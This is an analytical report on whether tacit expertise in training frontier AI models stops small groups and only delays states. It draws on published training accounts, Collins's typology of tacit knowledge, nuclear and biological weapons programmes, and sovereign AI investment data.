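# Expertise in Training Frontier AI Models as a Barrier to States and to Small Groups

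## What frontier training requires and which parts of it are tacit

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies make these models, most of them in the United States and China. Each model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers through a computation called a training run, which occupies many chips for weeks or months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020.

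Training a frontier model takes chips, electricity, money and data, which an outsider can roughly count. It also takes know-how, meaning everything a team must know to train a model well. Know-how is much harder to measure, and analysts disagree about who is held back by lacking it. Some think a lack of know-how stops small groups and only delays states, while others think it holds back most states too. A third camp thinks the barrier is computing power (or "compute") rather than know-how, and a fourth thinks small groups can skip training by using models that others have already trained. Judging between these views requires some idea of the decisions that people who train models spend their time on.

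### How a team makes a model

The leading companies disclose little about how they train their models. Nathan Lambert, who worked on an open model called Tülu 3, writes in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that even the structure of their training teams is a closely guarded secret. The fullest public accounts come from organisations slightly behind them. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a small model with 3 billion parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, documents six models, the largest with 375 billion parameters. The largest ranks first or second on most tests of coding and multi-step tasks compared with four open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) from the same period.

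The work starts with a cluster, a large set of chips connected to work on one computation. A big model does not fit on a single chip, so staff must decide how to divide it among many. The K2 team split each layer of its flagship model across the eight chips of one server, where the connections are fastest, and divided the training data among the servers. It rejected another common scheme, which gives each group of chips its own layers, because an earlier project had shown that chips would sit idle too long. Staff also choose how often to save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, because hardware will fail during the run. Within hours of the launch of Hugging Face's run, its 24-terabyte dataset overfilled a shared disk system, which began evicting files that the run still needed, and training speed collapsed. The engineers moved the data onto every server and kept a spare server, already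 loaded, to swap in whenever one failed.

A rule of thumb for how large a model the cluster can support is C ≈ 6ND, where C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. SmolLM3 was trained on 11 trillion tokens, which gives about 2 × 10^23 operations. The K2 flagship uses only about 23.6 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in its main phase, so it took roughly ten times as many operations. The rule doesn't determine whether to use a given number of operations on a bigger model or on more data. Hugging Face fixed the size first, because it wanted a model that ran on small devices, and then trained it on as much data as 384 chips could process in about a month.

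The next requirement is data. The K2 team scored 7.75 billion web documents with three automatic quality filters and sorted them into tiers. It then added about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text, written by other models, and left most of it unchecked. The team reasoned that a worked solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens, and that strict checking would reduce variety. Someone has to make such decisions, and intuition is a poor guide to them. Hugging Face reports, for instance, that scientific papers can make small models worse, even though they seem ideal for training. A published study recommended that computer code make up a quarter of the mixture, but when Hugging Face tried this, scores on English tests fell, and the team settled on a tenth. The K2 team lists reading randomly chosen documents by eye among the most valuable things it did.

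Teams settle most such choices with small trial runs, which they call ablations. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments, so the visible final run is the smaller part of the bill. Trial runs work because some quantities change predictably with size. The K2 team found that the best learning rate, the size of the step by which training adjusts the parameters, fell roughly as 1/√N. With N counted in billions of active parameters, the learning rates it used across all six models satisfy

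learning rate × √N ≈ 0.0007 to 0.0009,

so a value found cheaply on a small model gives a good first guess for a large one. Other quantities do not carry over. The data mixture that did best in the K2 team's runs at 1.5 billion parameters was, by its own forecast, the worst of three candidates at 32 billion. Staff have to decide which small results to believe, and that depends partly on having seen such results mislead before.

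Once the main run begins, engineers have to tell harmless oddities from faults. They watch the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It should fall smoothly, but on large models it sometimes jumps. In Abu Dhabi, an automatic monitor checked the loss every 30 minutes and restarted the run from the last checkpoint if the loss had exceeded one threshold for ten steps in a row and a higher threshold on at least one of them. This was usually enough. Near step 199,540 of the flagship's first phase, however, the run failed repeatedly at almost the same place, and it got past only when engineers went back about 3,500 steps. A little later, the software resumed from a single checkpoint more than forty times before another rollback, past that checkpoint, let the run continue. The team had deliberately left the monitor without a guard against such loops, so that repeated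 failure would bring in an engineer to decide how far to go back. The flagship's main run had 40 of these deeper rollbacks in total. Near the end of training, staff also switch to more carefully chosen text and much longer documents.

Hugging Face had a worse problem, in which the loss curve looked fine. After about 1 trillion tokens, roughly a tenth of the planned run, the new model was scoring lower than the company's older model had at the same stage of training, even though the new one had nearly twice as many parameters. The engineers suspected the code that splits the model between chips, the one major component they had not tested separately. It was giving every chip the same random seed, so the pieces of the model started out too alike. The engineers found the bug within a day, discarded the run and started again.

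After the main training run, a model can continue a text but is not yet good at carrying out tasks. Post-training teaches it to do so, increasingly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and an update makes successful behaviour more likely. Staff choose the tasks, write the checks, pick the checkpoint to start from and judge when to stop. For its flagship model, the K2 team trained five specialist versions, in areas such as search and scientific reasoning, and merged them into one. A recipe that works on one model can fail on another. On the smallest K2 model, reinforcement learning on mathematics made the answers lose their diversity, and the team recovered by alternating mathematics with coding. Many of the methods are public, and *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) traces them from research papers into seven open-source training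 frameworks and the technical reports of 13 large open-weight models. Users of those frameworks still report training failures, including loss of diversity. Finding a recipe that works can take months even for a team that starts from someone else's model, as Tülu 3's did. According to Interconnects, that project evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints over four to five months and used between 100 and 600 chips throughout.

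Staff also evaluate the model throughout training, and interpreting the scores takes skill. At one point in the training of a smaller K2 model, its score on a broad knowledge test dropped by about 28 percentage points with no matching jump in the loss. The score recovered by the next evaluation without intervention. At Hugging Face, a much smaller shortfall revealed a bug that justified discarding a tenth of the budget. Staff must distinguish a temporary drop from a serious bug while the chips are running, and Hugging Face could do so partly because it had kept the intermediate scores of an earlier model. A team on its first run has no such record of its own, but it can now use another team's, since the K2 team released 380 checkpoints.

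### Published, secret and tacit knowledge

Some of the know-how in these stages is already published, and anyone can copy it. For example, both teams used AdamW, an optimizer that turns the model's errors into changes to its parameters. They set its two averaging constants to 0.9 and 0.95 and capped the size of each update at 1.0.

A data mixture is just as easy to write down. Hugging Face's mixture for the first stage was 75% English web text, 12% text in other languages, 10% code and 3% mathematics. Most developers keep theirs secret, and the K2 team observes that developers rarely disclose the data and decisions behind even open-weight models. This is secret knowledge, meaning that it is explicit but withheld. Many of the techniques that materially improve AI systems, which RAND, a research organisation, calls algorithmic insights, are also secret knowledge.

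The judgement that an odd curve warrants a restart, by contrast, is tacit. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that people have not formulated explicitly, and perhaps cannot, and so cannot effectively pass on by wholly impersonal means. Hugging Face's engineers could explain afterwards why they restarted, but beforehand they had a sense that the model should be doing better than it was and an idea of where to look.

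A spy can steal a data mixture as a file, and any team with enough absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use outside knowledge, can use it at once. Tacit knowledge usually has to come with a person who has it, or the newcomer has to reinvent it by making the same mistakes. The classic evidence is from the 1970s, when the sociologist Harry Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser already working in America. He found that nobody succeeded from written sources alone, and that those who succeeded had all got something essential through personal contact, as Tim Thornton recounts in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*. Similarly, Soviet bomb designers had to reinvent American practice even though they had stolen American plans, according to Dennis in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013).

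Not everything missing from a research paper is tacit. Tunstall says in the abstract for his lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the final paper, but the Hugging Face playbook he co-wrote describes many of them. Researchers leave things out because space is short, failures are dull or embarrassing, and competitors read the papers, so these omissions last only until someone writes them up.

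### Which kinds of tacit knowledge apply to computer work

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who observed that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a person can recognize a friend's face among a million strangers without being able to say how. Polanyi left it unclear whether such knowledge could never be put into words or just hasn't been yet, and the difference matters a great deal for how long a barrier will last.

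Collins later separated tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is unspoken for no deep reason. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* gives the examples of secrets and "mismatched saliences", where an expert leaves something out without realizing the listener needs it. Somatic, or bodily, tacit knowledge is skill such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge is a grasp of what a community counts as right or good enough, which a person gets by living among people who have it. *Personal or Collective Knowledge* (Taber, 2013) explains that for Collins this knowledge resides in the society, not in any one person. Collins thinks people could in principle spell out the relational and bodily kinds, but sees no way at present to spell out the collective kind.

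AI training involves relational knowledge. For example, each chip needs its own random seed, a rule that an expert could easily explain but might forget to mention. Collins's category is slightly too broad for this report because it groups unspoken assumptions like this one with secrets such as a locked-up data recipe. This report treats secret knowledge separately because a thief could copy the recipe from a file, but not an assumption that nobody has written down.

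Bodily knowledge, taken literally, hardly matters in training models, because the physical work is typing. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the category but redefines it as whatever one can learn only by running code and reading the logs. The paper describes a system of AI agents that reconstructs the code behind machine-learning papers. The system studies the code of related papers, debugs its own attempts by running them, and picks up common conventions from clusters of similar projects. On 40 recent papers, its results fell short of the original code's performance by 10% on average. This is direct evidence that software can recover a fair amount of what papers leave out. But errors in this kind of test show up quickly, and repeating the test takes little compute, whereas Hugging Face's bug became visible only after 1 trillion tokens. The larger obstacle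 in a frontier run is the time and compute needed to learn each lesson.

Collective knowledge is the hardest kind to identify in training work. Li and colleagues use the term for conventions that software can infer from enough examples, which is weaker than what Collins meant. Training work does involve something closer to his meaning, in judging which published results to believe, which test scores the field takes seriously, and when a model is good enough to release. People seem to acquire these skills by working in the right places. The skills probably matter more for leading the field than for matching an existing model, because an imitator can use the finished model as its standard.

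Thornton argues that Collins confuses a person's knowledge with the task itself, because Collins counts human cycling as less tacit if a machine can ride a bicycle by formula, even though the cyclist knows nothing new. This seems a fair complaint about an account of knowledge, but the task is what matters for barriers. A team that installs the K2 team's loss monitor, which is described in enough detail to rebuild, can handle ordinary spikes without the experience that went into the design. Dennis describes the same change in biology, where copying DNA by the polymerase chain reaction once needed a technician with "golden hands" and later needed only a purchased machine. Copying a design can also pass on knowledge that neither the original builder nor the copier could state. Some of the laser builders succeeded because they reproduced a short electrical lead from an existing design without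 knowing that its length mattered. Model builders do much the same when they adopt a proven architecture. The K2 team borrowed the dimensions of three of its models from the Chinese Qwen3 family, and Hugging Face advises every team to begin from a design that others have already debugged.

### Barriers, targets and actors

A barrier can stop an actor, delay it, or make its project cost more. Dennis calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a show stopper, because a weapons programme without it fails more often early on, spends more and takes longer. But the extra cost can stop an actor that cannot pay it. Suppose an experienced team can train a certain model for a sum C, and a beginner, who will discard some runs, needs m times as much. A beginner with a budget smaller than mC will fail. A state may be able to pay for three wasted runs when a start-up cannot pay for one, so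 the same lack of knowledge would delay the state but stop the start-up.

The answer also depends on whether the target is the moving frontier or a fixed level of capability that was once the frontier, such as that of Llama 3, which Meta released in 2024. A country that always trails the leaders by two years will reach any fixed level two years late and will never reach the frontier. To close the gap, it must learn faster than the leaders, who learn from every training run. Hugging Face stresses that a team training a model each quarter improves much faster than one training a model each year.

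Pushing the frontier seems to require far more staff than repeating well-documented work. Hugging Face estimates that two or three people, given enough compute, could now do the main training of a model like Llama 3. This estimate comes from a company that has already trained several models, and it excludes post-training. Lambert estimates that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work. He thinks two to four focused engineers could apply the methods of Tülu 3, which has more than 20 authors.

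*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes six attributes for describing people who might misuse a downloaded model: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. These attributes also describe would-be trainers reasonably well, except that the relevant prior knowledge is of training models rather than of biology or hacking.

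The United States and China already have experienced teams, so their main challenge is keeping the lead or catching up. Rich states without a frontier developer, such as the United Arab Emirates, can pay for chips and salaries and can wait years for results, but they may lack a core of people who have done the work before. Poor or sanctioned states have less money or cannot buy chips openly, and they struggle to attract foreign engineers. However, they have intelligence services, the power to direct their own scientists, and patience, which helps in a slow process of trial and error.

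Small groups lack a state's money, legal powers and endurance, but their constraints differ. A small firm can recruit openly, rent a cluster and ask other engineers for advice, and is usually limited by how long investors will pay for failed runs. A criminal group can use stolen files and downloaded models, but it cannot easily advertise for training engineers or rent thousands of chips for months without drawing attention. It would also have to keep a specialist team together and hidden long enough to learn from its mistakes.

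## The case that know-how stops small groups and only delays states

Large technical projects have often proved harder to repeat than their written records suggest. The view that a lack of know-how stops small groups but only delays states applies this observation to AI. It has four premises:

1. Training a frontier model takes tacit knowledge as well as chips, data and published methods.
2. A team gains that knowledge only by doing the work or by bringing in people who have done it.
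3. Both routes take time, money, open recruitment and tolerance of failure.
4. States have these things or can get them, and small groups mostly cannot.

If all four hold, a state that starts without the know-how spends more and finishes late, but a small group usually runs out of money, people or time before it finishes.

The argument depends most on premise 4, that states can overcome the obstacles newcomers face and small groups cannot. Premises 1 to 3 establish only that these obstacles exist for both, so they do not explain why a lack of know-how would delay states but stop small groups. Unfortunately, the historical evidence is strongest for the other premises. Most of it comes from nuclear weapons, and every well-documented nuclear weapons programme has belonged to a state.

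### What nuclear programmes had to relearn

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) make the fullest case that written knowledge is not enough in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, studied the histories of the national programmes, and concluded that each new programme had to partly reinvent the bomb. They also present a good deal of evidence against their thesis. MacKenzie reprinted the study in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

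Some of the physicists who worked on the first atomic bomb expected its design to be easy once someone had produced the plutonium or enriched uranium. In May 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, thought that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory, that autumn, had room for 38 scientists and assistants. Less than three years later, Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was practical engineering, such as casting explosives without cracks and shaping plutonium, a metal nobody had handled before.

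Designers who worked decades later, with computer programs of up to a million lines, told MacKenzie and Spinardi that they still relied on judgement to know which of the programs' results to trust. One had tried to write a classified textbook on bomb design but couldn't get the knowledge onto paper. They estimated that a new designer took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. There are two reasons to give this testimony somewhat less weight. Several of the designers opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that only testing builds judgement helped their side. They had also spent their careers on compact, highly refined weapons with narrow margins, and the physics of a cruder bomb allows more error.

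The histories of other countries' programmes are less open to that suspicion. For each programme, the table gives the approximate dates that MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled and the help it had from an earlier programme.

| Programme | Start | First test | Years | Help from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed description of the American bomb |
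| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | A few scientists who had worked on bomb material, but not on design |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet equipment and general training, but little on design |

The Soviet team set out to copy the American bomb using a diagram and description from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for the Soviet Union. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, at first asked for 70 people but needed many times that number. He later wrote that the team had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. Fuchs's papers did give the team enough confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once.

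More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them wrote a manual from memory. They could list the bomb's components and explain its principle, but none knew how to make a container for melting plutonium. In 1944 British planners had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them on weapons. Even hiring veterans brought Britain only part of the knowledge, because it had been spread among thousands of people.

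One person could carry the know-how to build a smaller machine. Dennis describes the early cyclotrons, particle accelerators that Ernest Lawrence invented at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers on them, yet builders elsewhere often failed unless they had one of his students. Merle Tuve, among the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his own machine in Washington would work. The value of a single hire therefore depends on how much of the work that person's experience covers.

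Dennis's clearest case is the second US weapons laboratory, which the government opened at Livermore, California, in 1952. Its designers had access to everything that Los Alamos had written down, but their first two tests, in 1953, both fizzled, and one of the bombs did not knock down the tower it stood on. Dennis puts much of the blame on missing tacit knowledge, though he adds that the designers wanted to build something new. MacKenzie and Spinardi put more stress on the new designs, because Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos and had filled both bombs with an untried uranium compound. They also report that the foreign programmes' first tests, which used a type of bomb already known to work, all seem to have succeeded. Livermore's failures are therefore better evidence of how hard it is to innovate without experience than of how hard it is to repeat what others have done.

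The dates in the table are also imperfect evidence about know-how, because each of these countries had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium as well as design a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken, and that later programmes had an important advantage because they already knew that a bomb was possible and roughly which approaches worked.

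Later nuclear weapons programmes could buy much of the equipment that earlier ones had built, but they still struggled. American officials say that China gave Pakistan a proven bomb design, yet Pakistan took several years to master the part that compresses the core. Iraq bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, but after about 15 years it had no settled design. MacKenzie and Spinardi say its main weakness was a shortage of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also wrecked the reactor that was probably meant to supply its plutonium. Inspectors dismantled the programme after the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq's delay led to failure because other countries acted before it had finished. Dennis sees such delay as the practical value of missing know-how, since it gives outsiders time to use diplomacy, economic pressure or sabotage.

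Delay is even more dangerous for a group in hiding. If, for illustration, the police had a one-in-five chance each year of finding such a group and breaking it up, its chance of surviving T years would be 0.8^T, or about 41% over the four years the Soviet Union took and 13% over the nine China took. Most states don't face that risk on their own territory, which is a good reason to believe premise 4 even though the nuclear record includes no small groups.

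### The Nth Country Experiment

The best-known evidence against the need for tacit knowledge also comes from Livermore. In 1964 the laboratory began a secret project called the Nth Country Experiment. Its purpose, according to the declassified report quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, was to find out whether a few capable physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons could produce a credible design from unclassified sources. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified documents, describes how the project worked. Livermore chose two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because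 the managers worried that a raised eyebrow from an expert might give something away.

The physicists chose the more difficult plutonium bomb over the simpler kind, which fires one piece of uranium into another, partly because it was a more interesting problem. After about three person-years of work they had a design detailed enough for a machine shop to build. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aeroplane or a truck. James Frank, an experienced Livermore designer, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the scale of Hiroshima.

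This result shows that tacit knowledge about design can stop being an effective barrier. Some of the best physicists in the world worked on the problem in the early 1940s, and twenty years later three beginners solved it on paper. The three knew that a bomb would work, and they could draw on two decades of published research on explosives, shock waves and reactors. They were also unusually able. Frank placed them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and when asked whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested that they could not.

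However, the three physicists had eliminated much of the research but almost none of the production, and nobody built their bomb. A design specifies shapes, materials and timings, but building a working device requires people who can make parts to those specifications, test them and fix whatever goes wrong. The Soviet and British teams had spent much of their effort on this work. The experiment's report assumed that its imaginary country would have explosives plants, workshops and a bunker for tests. To make 50 kilograms of plutonium, the country would also need a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, costing about $60 million at the time, and several hundred staff to run them.

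If a group could buy the plutonium or uranium, it would not need most of that production, and the gap between states and small groups would narrow. Selden later said that a terrorist group could build a bomb if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. MacKenzie and Spinardi report a long dispute about whether a small group could take short cuts to a crude weapon, and they do not rule it out. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article, they add that South Africa's small secret programme took such short cuts to some extent, but that American intelligence knew about the programme and could follow it in reasonable detail.

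### Secret weapons programmes in biology

Biological weapons offer a better test of premise 4, because a non-state group has tried to make them and the materials are much easier to obtain. The main study is *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University. It draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists and concludes that lack of access to expertise is the greatest barrier to making such weapons. Living organisms react to small changes in their surroundings and in how people handle them, so written procedures leave out a great deal. One well-known bird flu experiment took ten years of preparation and four years of research by a large team, and was published as an eight-page article.

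*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews a book that compares five biological weapons programmes. The United States worked for almost three decades and built everything it needed for research, production and testing, but never made a biological weapon that suited its armed forces. The Soviet Union spent more and produced hundreds of tons of anthrax bacteria, but also fell short of its aims. Both countries suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved work from one site or team to another. The smaller programmes, run by Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, never came close to achieving their aims.

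The cult Aum Shinrikyo is the most useful case for judging small groups, since it had plenty of money and was willing to kill. When it moved its biological work from Tokyo to the Mount Fuji area for fear of discovery, it lost know-how it had built up in Tokyo, and the work failed. A legitimate laboratory could have moved slowly, kept its staff together and asked colleagues for help when an experiment stopped working. Yet the cult also made sarin, a nerve gas, and killed more than a dozen people by releasing it in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Since the cult overcame the know-how barrier in chemistry but not in biology, claims about small groups need to specify the task.

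Iraq and South Africa were states, but their programmes also did badly, so the five programmes do not divide neatly into states that succeeded late and a group that failed. Like Aum Shinrikyo's, their programmes were secret as well as modest in size. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, argues that secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge within a programme, and Egert notes that in the Soviet case it raised costs and harmed the science. This suggests replacing part of premise 4, because the ability to work openly may matter as much as being a state, and a single cult is weak evidence for any rule about non-state groups.

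Better tools might weaken the barrier. Eden asks whether the book's argument will still hold with CRISPR, a gene-editing method far quicker and more precise than its predecessors. According to George Mason University's (2024) introduction to a podcast with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, she answers that new technologies, including AI, create problems of their own that take new expertise to solve. That is probably true of new tools but less true of old ones, as the history of PCR machines shows.

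### How far the comparison holds for AI

The nuclear timetables are a poor guide to AI. A large part of the four to nine years in the table went into building an industry to make plutonium or uranium. A team training a model needs scarce and expensive chips, but it can buy or rent them from companies that already make them, unless someone prevents the sale. The delay from inexperience alone could be much shorter than the dates suggest, but the nuclear record does not show how much shorter.

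Premise 1, that the work takes tacit knowledge, holds in a narrower form. Nobody has to learn to cast explosives or keep a bacterial culture alive to train a model, and a program's properties don't change over a week. The tacit knowledge still needed is judgement about evidence, which closely resembles the judgement needed in bomb design. Livermore's designers had to decide which of a simulation's predictions to trust, just as the K2 team had to decide which of its small trials to believe. Software did not remove the need for judgement in weapons work, even when the laboratories had the fastest computers in the world.

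Premise 2 is wrong because a team can gain the knowledge by copying, as well as by practice or from practitioners. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that copying a computer program is much easier than writing it, whereas people have to re-create tacit knowledge. Two bombs made to the same design can differ, since batches of material vary and workers fill gaps in the instructions in their own ways. Training code and its settings can be copied exactly, and they contain many of the judgements that went into them. The step from design to product is also shorter for a model. Three physicists with a bomb design still needed a reactor and several hundred people, but three engineers with complete, working training code and the data mainly need a cluster like the one the code was written for. If their cluster is different, the code may fail in ways its writers never met, and the engineers would then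 have to learn by practice.

Engineers who train models also get much more feedback than nuclear weapon designers did. A nuclear explosion destroys nearby instruments within moments, and designers could not put sensors where they most wanted measurements without spoiling the bomb. They mostly learned the combined effect of many processes, which several theories might explain. Engineers who train a model can record the loss at every step, inspect any parameter, change one setting and rerun the trial. A beginner can therefore gain a good deal of experience in weeks, on small models, without anyone's permission. Problems that appear only at full scale, like Hugging Face's bug, are still slow and expensive to learn from.

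This changes how much each factor in premise 3 matters. In AI, tolerating failure mostly means paying for wasted chip time, so money matters more than it did in bomb design and patience matters less. Open recruitment is still valuable, but a team repeating well-documented work can use code and records in place of some of the people it would otherwise need. A team that wants to go beyond published work cannot make that substitution, and its position is closer to Livermore's in 1953.

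Premise 4 holds best for groups that have to hide. It holds less well for a small company with rich investors, which can work in the open and may move faster than a ministry. According to Zhang, only institutions of 100 people or more meet the organisational requirements for sustained frontier research, since they can run several lines of work at once and keep knowledge when individuals leave. The figure of 100 is a reasonable guess, because the lower tiers of Zhang's scale come from research on terrorist groups and the top tier goes beyond that research. It is compatible with Hugging Face's estimate that two or three people would be enough for a model like Llama 3, because those people would be repeating known work.

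The claim that states suffer only a delay also holds less well for AI than for nuclear weapons. When China tested its first bomb in 1964, nineteen years after the United States, the bomb was still a formidable weapon, because a country needs only a few bombs to frighten its enemies. An AI model loses its advantage much faster, so a late model may amount to a failure rather than a delay, depending on what the state wanted it for.

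## The case that know-how holds back most states too

Many governments have the money and patience that small groups lack, yet American and Chinese companies make virtually all frontier models. Some analysts take this to suggest that the important divide is between those two countries and everyone else, and that a lack of know-how helps keep the others out. The two countries have about 90% of the computing power for developing and running frontier AI, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, first published in April 2026.

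Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) defend a version of this view in *Sovereign by necessity?*. They wrote after an episode in June 2026, when the US government told Anthropic, an American developer, that it needed licences to give foreigners access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, including customers in allied countries. Access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski ask whether a country that does not want to depend on such decisions could build its own frontier models.

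They answer that it could build last year's model but could not keep up. They cite a 2024 estimate that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so old capabilities soon become affordable. But the cost of a leading training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, so a state that wants to stay level must keep multiplying its spending. It also needs the know-how that the leading laboratories have accumulated, which Woodward and Rogoyski say money alone does not buy. A state that starts with almost nothing also has no research workforce at home and cannot hire one at national scale.

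Woodward and Rogoyski give each of these two claims about know-how a single clause in a long paper, with no separate evidence. They also remark that AI experts migrate to the countries with the greatest rewards and the most powerful infrastructure, which suggests that money does attract some of them. The claims are consistent only if a state can hire individuals but cannot buy the working organisation that made them effective.

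Training even last year's model takes more know-how than its falling cost suggests. The computing power needed to reach a given result halves every eight months only for teams that keep up with the latest methods. At that rate, a state whose methods were two years out of date would need 2^(24/8) = 8 times as much computing power as an up-to-date team to reach the same result. A rich state could perhaps afford that for an old model, but hardly for a frontier one.

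### Why complex technology is hard to copy

Scholars of international relations have generally assumed that latecomers have an advantage, because they can copy the leaders' technology and avoid their mistakes. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that this advantage has shrunk for advanced weapons. Copying is cheaper than inventing only if the copier can easily build up the means to use foreign designs and the know-how behind those designs spreads quickly. Gilli and Gilli think that both conditions held around 1900 and that growing complexity has since undermined them.

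A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. An aircraft with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts that might interfere with each other, or about 125,000 pairs for 500 parts and 45 billion for 300,000. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Even three loose screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft's low visibility to radar.

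The Gillis say a country's absorptive capacity includes laboratories, testing and production facilities, a skilled workforce and the knowledge built up in earlier projects. A century ago, a country could borrow much of this from its civilian industry. Rolls-Royce, for instance, delivered a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business. Modern weapons need tools and skills that civilian firms do not have, and a company that builds military aircraft may not understand warships. The know-how also spreads more slowly, because it is largely tacit and no one person has much of it. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the American F-35 fighter, so a defector could take only a fraction of the project's knowledge.

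The Gillis test the theory on two rising powers. In 1906 Britain launched the Dreadnought, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, but it matched the new design within three to five years. When the fleets met at Jutland in 1916, the British hit with 2.45% of their shots and the Germans with 2.3%. China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. It had foreign partners and stolen American designs, and from 2010 to 2015 it had about $22 billion for engines. It put the J-20 into service in 2017, but three of the four J-20s that flew at its main air show the next year had Russian engines. The Gillis judge the aircraft inferior to the American F-22 in several respects.

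The Gillis' evidence on China stops in early 2019 and depends partly on anonymous sources. It is stronger evidence for a delay of twenty years or more than for permanent exclusion, and they say China is not destined to fail.

The theory also drew a published response from Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh in *Correspondence* (2019), which the Gillis co-authored. In earlier passages that the Gillis quote, Horowitz wrote that specific technologies are not difficult to copy, and that military technology could become more "lootable" as its links with commercial industry grow. Mauro Gilli told Gady (2019), in *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that the most common objection was that a state with enough political will can find a way. He replied that some production techniques take long experience to master, however much a country wants them. This is a good reply to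 anyone who expects quick results, but it leaves open the possibility that a determined state will eventually master the techniques.

Horowitz's point about commercial technology matters more for AI. The Gillis' theory works best where the leader's tools and skills have no civilian use, but AI training is largely a civilian activity. A newcomer can buy the chips and practise on small models that have commercial uses of their own. In this respect a country entering AI today looks more like Rolls-Royce during the First World War than like China's fighter programme. Errors also do less harm in AI, since minor flaws may cause an aircraft to crash but still leave a model useful.

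The theory fits China poorly when applied to AI. China struggled to copy a fighter jet, but it is now one of the two countries that make frontier models, whatever mix of education, hiring and espionage got it there. Complexity alone does not explain why China makes these models while Japan and Germany do not.

The concept of absorptive capacity is also difficult to apply here, because the Gillis' definition includes equipment as well as knowledge. By this definition, a state without a large cluster lacks absorptive capacity even if its engineers know exactly how to use one. The theory may therefore correctly predict that most states will lag, but it can't be used to determine whether the cause is a lack of know-how or a lack of chips.

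### What national programmes have achieved

Governments have put a good deal of money into sovereign AI projects. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), a commentary on the index's August update, reports that the index now covers 184 projects in 67 countries and the European Union. But the United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment. These totals mix money already spent with money that governments have only announced.

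More than three-fifths of the projects name a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company. Much of this dependence is on equipment, so it is only limited evidence that most states lack know-how. Data centres and other infrastructure make up 59% of all projects, and one American company, NVIDIA, supplies the chips for 45% of those. Buying these chips does not show whether a government has people who can train a model on them.

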